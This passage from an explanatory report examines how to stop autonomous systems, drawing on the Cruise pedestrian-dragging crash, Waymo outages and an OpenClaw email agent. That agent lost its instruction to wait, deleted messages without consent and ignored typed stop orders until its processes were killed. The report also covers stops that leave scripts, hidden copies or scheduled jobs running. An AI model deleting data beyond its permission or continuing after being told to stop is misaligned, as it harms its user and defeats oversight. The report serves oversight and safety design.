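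| 1.83 | Began to pull over, dragging her | No live view |
| By 5 | Was still pulling over | Live video and sound |
| 5.8 | Detected abnormal wheel movement and began slowing to a stop | Live video and sound |
| 8.8 | Came to rest | Live video and sound |

Within seconds, the car also sent a three-second clip of the collision. The car had dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Some of the remote staff apparently knew much of what had happened. According to notes from an internal Cruise review, one operator described the pedestrian on the car's bonnet and the sound of the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. This evidence is second-hand. Cruise's outside lawyers learned of the two operators only after the company had made large job cuts, and neither gave an interview afterwards.

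Remote staff appear to have had some power to keep a stationary car from moving, since first responders later told them to disable it and keep it parked. A command to stop it mid-manoeuvre would probably have come too late to make much difference. If an operator first saw live video at 5 seconds and needed the 1.8 seconds assumed in the earlier braking example to receive the picture, react and send a command, the command would have arrived at 6.8 seconds, a second after the car had begun to stop by itself. An operator who connected sooner might have stopped the car a few feet earlier.

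It could have mattered much more if the car had not detected the problem with its wheels. The car might then have continued for up to 100 feet, and the remaining 80 feet would have taken about seven seconds at 7.7 miles per hour.

Requiring approval before the car moved again would have removed the time pressure. Koopman argued that because the stopped car had recently detected a pedestrian, whom it had probably hit and then lost track of, it should have needed at least permission from remote staff before going any further. Instead it moved again after about a twentieth of a second. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same point and adds that Cruise could have kept a safety driver in the car while the technology was still under development. Exponent similarly found that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would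 have investigated before driving on.

Remote approval would have helped only if the worker giving it had examined the video. A worker who saw only the label "side impact" might have agreed to the manoeuvre. The short clip and the live cameras provided better evidence, including the pedestrian's legs, which were visible beside the car throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify them as a person's.

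Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and changed how it classified collisions. The company said the car would have stayed where it was with the update. Requiring human approval before a car moves after a collision would address not just the error Cruise had found but also misreadings nobody had anticipated, though it would leave cars standing in traffic after some minor bumps.

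Information also moved slowly within the company. The contractors in Arizona had seen the collision within seconds, but the first company-wide message reporting that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath came at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours later. An engineer had worked this out from data held at the remote assistance centre.

### When a local veto fails

| | Überlingen | Austin | San Francisco |
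|---|---|---|---|
| What the remote party knew | Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet and converging, but not what TCAS had advised | The car's question; Waymo's assistants can also watch its cameras | Nothing until after the car had moved off, then video and sound of the collision |
| What the local agent knew | The order to descend and the advice to climb | There might be a school bus with active signals ahead | It had hit something, which it wrongly placed at its side |
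| Who had the last word | The Tupolev's crew | The car | The car |
| Would a different rule have helped? | Yes, if both crews had followed the same source | Only if a "No" could not release the car by itself | Yes, if the car had needed approval to move again |

The local agent made the final decision in all three cases. In Überlingen and Austin it could have refused bad guidance but accepted it. In San Francisco the car initiated the harmful action itself, without any guidance.

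A veto adds little when both sides depend on the same mistaken information. Before the Swiss near miss of 2011, someone had entered the Airbus's cleared altitude into Geneva's system as 28,000 feet instead of 25,000. FlightGlobal reported that five controllers missed the error. Radar stations had picked up the altitude the Airbus's crew selected, but neither control centre had access to it. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, could still detect the conflict because it did not use the controllers' record. A robotaxi and its remote assistant are less independent of each other than TCAS and the controllers were, since most of what the assistant sees comes through the car's own sensors.

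The local agent may also be unsure of the fact that would justify its refusal, as the car in Austin was. Designers can look for this problem before an accident by listing the questions a car may send to a remote operator and noting what evidence the car would still have if each answer were wrong. If it would have none, a second opinion or a longer wait offers more protection than letting the car reject the answer.

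When an autonomous system acts on a faulty local reading, the remote party needs a way to stop it. The power to refuse orders did not stop the Cruise car from acting on its own mistake. The remote party needed a veto over the car's next movement, and the car had to remain stopped long enough for somebody to use it. Such a veto is most practical after rare events that the car can detect even when it gets the details wrong. The Cruise car, for example, detected the impact but got its location wrong.

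A refusal can also fail if the other side does not hear about it. When the Tupolev's pilot pulled back on the controls, the descent briefly stopped steepening, but nobody told the controller that the crew had conflicting advice. He had received no acknowledgement of his first instruction, so he repeated it. Two seconds later, the pilot pushed the controls forward again. The recordings cannot prove that the repeated instruction made him do so, but a report of "TCAS climb" would have given the controller a reason not to insist.

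An unreported refusal is more dangerous when an operator directs several machines that can collide. If one delivery robot refuses to leave a narrow crossing and does not report it, the operator may assume it has left and send another robot into the same space. This can happen even when the first robot was right to stay.

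## Whether a stop takes effect and leaves things safe

Each rule for settling a disagreement between operator and machine works only if the stop takes effect and leaves the machine in a safe state. Factory engineers dealt with both requirements long before anyone needed to stop a software agent.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for factory robots:

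- Category 0: the machine loses power at once.
- Category 1: the machine brakes under power, in a controlled way, and loses power once it is still.
- Category 2: the machine stops in a controlled way and keeps its power.

A Category 0 stop depends on the least equipment, so it is the safer choice when the control system may be at fault. But it cuts power, so the machine can't use its motors to brake. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts to a halt. According to a robot manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, a robot arm may also swing off its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can.

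Cutting power to the wheels may not stop a delivery robot quickly enough if it is travelling at 13 miles per hour. If it rolls freely, slowing by 0.2 metres per second each second, it travels another 84 metres, whereas motors that brake at 3 metres per second each second stop it in less than 6 metres. Designers can prevent the long roll by fitting spring-loaded brakes that clamp shut when power is lost, which also keep the robot from rolling down a hill.

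Category 1 is safer for a machine with a lot of momentum and working controls, such as a heavy grinding wheel. Because it relies on those controls while the machine slows down, the robot manual specifies that the power goes off after one second or once the robot is still. A faulty controller can then do damage for at most one more second.

A category 2 stop suits a pause in normal work. An arm holding a heavy part, for example, keeps its position and can resume quickly. But a motor that still has power can start again because of a fault or a wrong command, so wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out category 2 for emergencies. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that the stops a machine needs depend on a risk assessment of that machine.

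### The agent that kept deleting email

Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, used an AI agent called OpenClaw to help with her email. It ran on a Mac mini, and she sent it instructions from her phone. In February 2026 she asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to.

The same instruction to wait had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software summarises the agent's working memory to make room. The summary left out the instruction, as she explained in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The agent then began deleting messages, and one of its commands included a comment about continuing until everything old was gone.

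Yue's screenshot shows her attempts to stop it:

| Time | Her message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | She asked what was going on |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

The deletions continued. She ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb", as Fortune (2026) quoted her. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), she told the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine. It apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but the promise was unreliable because the next compaction could drop it too.

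Two controls had failed, and both were text for the agent to read. Yue had set up management by consent, but the requirement to ask her existed only as a sentence in the agent's memory. If the agent's login had let it read and label email but not delete it, the agent could not have deleted any email even after losing that sentence.

### What happened to her messages

OpenClaw cancelled the agent's current run only if the whole incoming message matched an entry on a short list of stop words. It passed any other message to the agent as conversation.

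The list then contained "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", and the program also accepted the command "/stop". OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that a message had to match a listed word exactly, apart from capital letters and surrounding spaces. None of Yue's three orders was on the list. The program treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as conversation, although "stop" alone should have worked.

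Chat messages could take a long time to reach the agent. Clawdbot's *Command Queue* (2025), documentation written under the program's earlier name and updated in January 2026, describes a default setting that collected new messages and delivered them together after the current run ended. With that setting, the agent would have received Yue's orders only after it finished deleting. This explanation is likely but not certain, because it is not known whether Yue had changed the setting.

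The developers responded within days. The first version of their fix added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" but still left out "do not do that". A release described by OpenClaw (2026) added that phrase and stop words in several other languages, but still required the stop phrase to be the entire message. Exact matching keeps the program from halting when somebody writes "stop at the chemist's on Tuesday", but a frightened person may not remember the approved wording. A needless halt usually loses a few minutes of work, so looser matching during an active run would probably be better, even if it caused some needless halts.

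OpenClaw has since changed the default for ordinary messages too. According to its *Command queue*, they now reach the agent during a run, before the model's next decision, but commands that are already running still finish first. If one command deletes 10,000 emails, a message sent after it starts arrives too late to stop it. Even a message that arrives in time doesn't force the model to stop.

A stop can therefore operate at three levels:

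| Form of stop | What has to work |
|---|---|
| A message that the model reads | The message arrives in time, and the model understands it and complies |
| A command that the surrounding program recognises | The program matches the wording and cancels the run |
| An outside control that ends processes or cuts access | The operator can reach the control, and the agent can't disable it |

Yue's messages operated at the first level, although she had good reason to expect them to operate at the second. Only a stop at the third level worked, and she had to be near the computer to use it. The small verified shutdown module that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed would also be at the third level.

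Physical machines have the same queueing problem. *The stop() command*, part of the documentation for the motor-control software tl-elliptec, explains that the stop signal skips the queue because it would otherwise wait behind the movement it was meant to interrupt. But the signal works only on continuous motion and a few maintenance routines. It can't halt a small motor's movement to a fixed position once the motor has received the order.

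### What a stop for a software agent has to cover

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The NCSC added that, besides ending the agent's own process, the organisation may also need to restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the AI model that makes its decisions.

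Each of these measures leaves something running. Suppose an agent has written a script that deletes old files one at a time. Cutting off the model prevents new decisions, but the script keeps deleting files because it doesn't need the model. Ending the script stops the deletions on that computer, but the agent may have started another script elsewhere. In OpenClaw, a stop phrase aborts the current run, but to end a background process the user has to ask the agent to kill it, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. This method is unreliable when the agent is ignoring its user.

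Agents started by other agents and scheduled jobs are easier to miss. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies including the NCSC, notes that some agents start others to handle parts of a task. OpenClaw's stop command also stops any agents that the cancelled run started and reports how many it stopped, so the user can check that number against what she expected. A job that the agent has scheduled for later is harder to find because it does not appear in any list of running processes until it starts.

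If a program halts the current task first, the next one may start before the program clears the queue. OpenClaw therefore cancels waiting tasks before active ones. Software that automatically restarts stalled work also has to distinguish a task that crashed from one that somebody stopped, or it will undo the stop.

An operator can also take away the agent's access by cancelling its passwords, digital keys and logged-in sessions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC counts these as part of an agent's "blast radius" and advises giving each agent its own identity and only the access it needs. If an agent shares a key with its user or with other agents, cancelling the key locks them all out, so an operator may hesitate to cancel it on suspicion alone.

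Cancelling a key works only if other systems detect the cancellation. The six agencies warned that some systems check permission only at start-up and then rely on the stored result. In their example, a customer-support agent could still use sensitive account functions because of a stored permission. Checking permission at every request prevents this but makes each request a little slower.

Keys that expire by themselves limit the damage from a copy nobody has found. If a hidden copy takes one action every five seconds and the operator has blocked all renewals, it could take up to 720 more actions with a one-hour key, or up to 60 with a five-minute key. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the security researcher Jim Sherlock recommended time-limited access so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

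The same article raised the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT may stop an agent that a company uses inside another firm's software. The vendor can cut off the model, and the customer can cancel access to its own accounts, so a complete stop may need both. It helps if they agree before an incident who will call whom, particularly if the agent works overnight. The NCSC suggested that organisations might run early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch.

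### A payment that outlives the agent

Suppose an agent pays suppliers by sending a bank one £20,000 order a second, starting at 10:00:00. The operator sees that the invoices are forgeries and uses an outside control, which ends every process and cancels the agent's keys just before 10:00:05. By then the bank has accepted five orders, and it pays out £100,000 over the next minute.

If the agent had 50 invoices to pay, the operator's stop prevented the last 45 payments, worth £900,000. It could not prevent the first five, because they no longer depended on the agent.

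To stop those five as well, someone has to be able to cancel them at the bank. If the bank held each order for ten minutes, the operator would have that long, instead of a few seconds, to notice the forgery and act. She would also need the right to cancel orders under her own name, because she has just revoked the agent's keys. The hold would also delay every legitimate payment, so a company might use it only for new suppliers or large amounts.

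Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause errors. An agent paying invoices may have sent a payment but not yet recorded it. After a restart, its records show the invoice as unpaid, so it pays again. If each payment has a unique reference, the bank can reject the duplicate. The operator should also check with the bank which payments went out, since the agent's records may be missing the actions that were in progress when it stopped.

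Some actions cannot be reversed. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A stop command seconds later would not have restored that customer's place, so actions like this need to be checked before the agent takes them.

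### When standing still does harm

In the simple case for stopping whenever in doubt, a needless stop did 1 unit of harm and a collision did 100, so a stop was justified if the chance of a collision was above about 1 per cent. If the vehicle instead halts in a traffic lane and a needless stop does 20 units of harm, that threshold rises to 20/120, or about 17 per cent. An operator whose alarms are false nine times out of ten would then do more harm by stopping the vehicle (18 units on average) than by letting it continue (10). It would be better to give the vehicle somewhere safe to stop, but robotaxis have often stopped in the road.

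On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But they sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant for confirmation, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

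Waymo cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during the outage, according to company data cited by city officials in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at a substation. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

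Long waits build up quickly when questions arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose ten assistants each answer one question a minute, or 600 an hour in total, and 900 questions an hour arrive. After one hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. Asking for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car at a quiet junction, but when hundreds of cars ask during a blackout, the waiting cars block the streets. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

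During the power outage, Waymo eventually suspended its service and ordered the fleet to pull over and park, which left the cars in a much better state than halting them where they were. It has since given the cars more information about power cuts so that they can pass dark traffic signals more decisively. This should reduce requests for human confirmation, but it also removes a check that the company had introduced out of caution.

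A single car can also do harm by stopping. In March 2026, a Waymo car picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, stopped sideways across the road in the middle of a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. Waymo's remote assistants could advise the car but not drive it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, got in after about 30 seconds, and took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car. The ambulance had found another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences.

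Weeks later, on 31 March, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). A suspected system failure had triggered the cars' safety stops, according to Caixin Global (2026). Some passengers remained in their cars for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Others could have opened the doors but were afraid to, because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Republic. There were minor collisions, and police said nobody was injured.

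Whether a stopped car is in a safe state depends on the road around it and on how many other cars have stopped at the same time.

### A minimum for the minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the state in which an automated car should end a trip it can't complete. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it roughly as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Under the standard, either pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in the lane can qualify.

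The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, called for this definition to include a minimum safety standard, as he had for four years. "Minimal" suggests a low risk, but without such a standard it may mean only the lowest risk the car was able to achieve.

Smith's argument also concerns which automation level companies may claim for their cars. A Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, whereas a Level 3 car may rely on a person to take over when it asks. If any halt counted as a minimal risk condition, nearly every car that can brake would meet this requirement. Smith said that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help in a way a human driver would not. He would accept Level 4 if the car kept moving safely or reached a proper minimal risk condition while it waited, and said he did not know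 which of these Waymo's cars did.

A fixed minimum such as "always leave the traffic lane" would sometimes be impossible to meet, for example when a car's steering fails in a tunnel and it has to stop in its lane. Smith's comparison with a human driver suggests a more workable minimum, because a human with broken steering would stop there too. At a traffic light that has lost power, a human in a working car would take her turn and drive on, so an automated car that stayed there for ten minutes would not meet this minimum.

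Even a good minimum for each car wouldn't prevent every jam. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so somebody had to free them in the right order. An assistant who handles each car's question separately may tell a car to proceed when the car in front can't move. Smith also suggested that the jam may have happened because the cars rejected every answer the assistants gave. Waymo blames the backlog, but a car that can refuse guidance could get stuck this way, much like the pair in Hornig and Mirsky's safety trap.

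### When the link to the operator fails

A stop command sent over a dead connection has no effect, and the operator may not know that it failed to arrive. Designers can deal with this by having the operator's computer send the machine a short message at regular intervals to confirm the connection. If the messages cease, the machine begins to stop by itself, without needing a stop command.

The designer must decide how many missing messages should trigger the stop. Suppose a delivery robot should receive two messages a second, and the network loses 1 per cent of them at random. If one missing message is enough, the robot halts needlessly about 72 times an hour. If it takes three in a row, a needless halt happens about once in 140 hours, but the robot can travel almost 9 metres at full speed before it reacts. Real networks lose messages in clusters, for example under a bridge, so needless halts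 would be more common than this.

A network failure can also cut off a whole fleet at once. Smith said a blackout might take down wireless communications, and he and the legal scholar Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans that cover lost communications as well as overloaded assistants and retrieval crews. If every robotaxi in a city stops where it is when the link fails, the result will resemble what happened in Wuhan.

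A vehicle that loses its link therefore has to choose between halting at once and first finishing a short manoeuvre. Let r be the chance per minute that a vehicle standing in the lane is involved in a collision, T the number of minutes until somebody moves it, and m the chance of a collision while it drives to a safe place. Driving on is better when

m < r × T.

Suppose, for illustration, that standing in the lane carries a risk (r) of 0.1 per cent per minute and help takes 20 minutes (T) to arrive. The total risk of waiting there is about 2 per cent. If the vehicle is sound and could reach a side street with a risk (m) of 0.01 per cent, it should go. If its steering is failing and the risk of moving is 5 per cent, it should halt where it is. Losing the link does not mean that the brakes or sensors are faulty, so m stays low, but T may grow because nobody can guide the vehicle remotely.

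This favours letting the vehicle finish, within limits the designers set beforehand. It may complete the crossing it has begun and pull in at the first safe place, but it shouldn't start anything that would have needed the operator's approval. It also needs a maximum time or distance, after which a separate circuit brakes it and cuts the power, as in a category 1 stop. Without that limit, permission to finish safely could allow the vehicle to complete the whole trip.

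Software agents need the same kind of limit. If an agent stops halfway through moving records from one database to another, some records may end up in neither, so it should finish the current batch or undo it. The definition of a batch has to come from outside the agent. Otherwise, finishing the batch could mean finishing the whole task, which is what Yue's agent was doing when it continued to delete her email.

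When a lost link returns, it may deliver orders that are no longer safe. An operator's order to cross the road could arrive 40 seconds late, after the gap in the traffic has closed. Guidance should therefore carry a timestamp and expire after a few seconds. The machine should still obey a late stop command, since doing so usually does little harm, and it should stay stopped until the operator clears it to move.

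Until the link returns, only someone beside the machine can stop or move it. Yue reached her computer within minutes because it was in the same building or nearby, and the Austin police officer could get into the car only after he got through to Waymo's staff. A delivery robot could carry a stop button for passers-by. Some people would press it for fun, but on a pavement that would only delay the delivery. A similar button on a robotaxi would need to make the car pull over before stopping.
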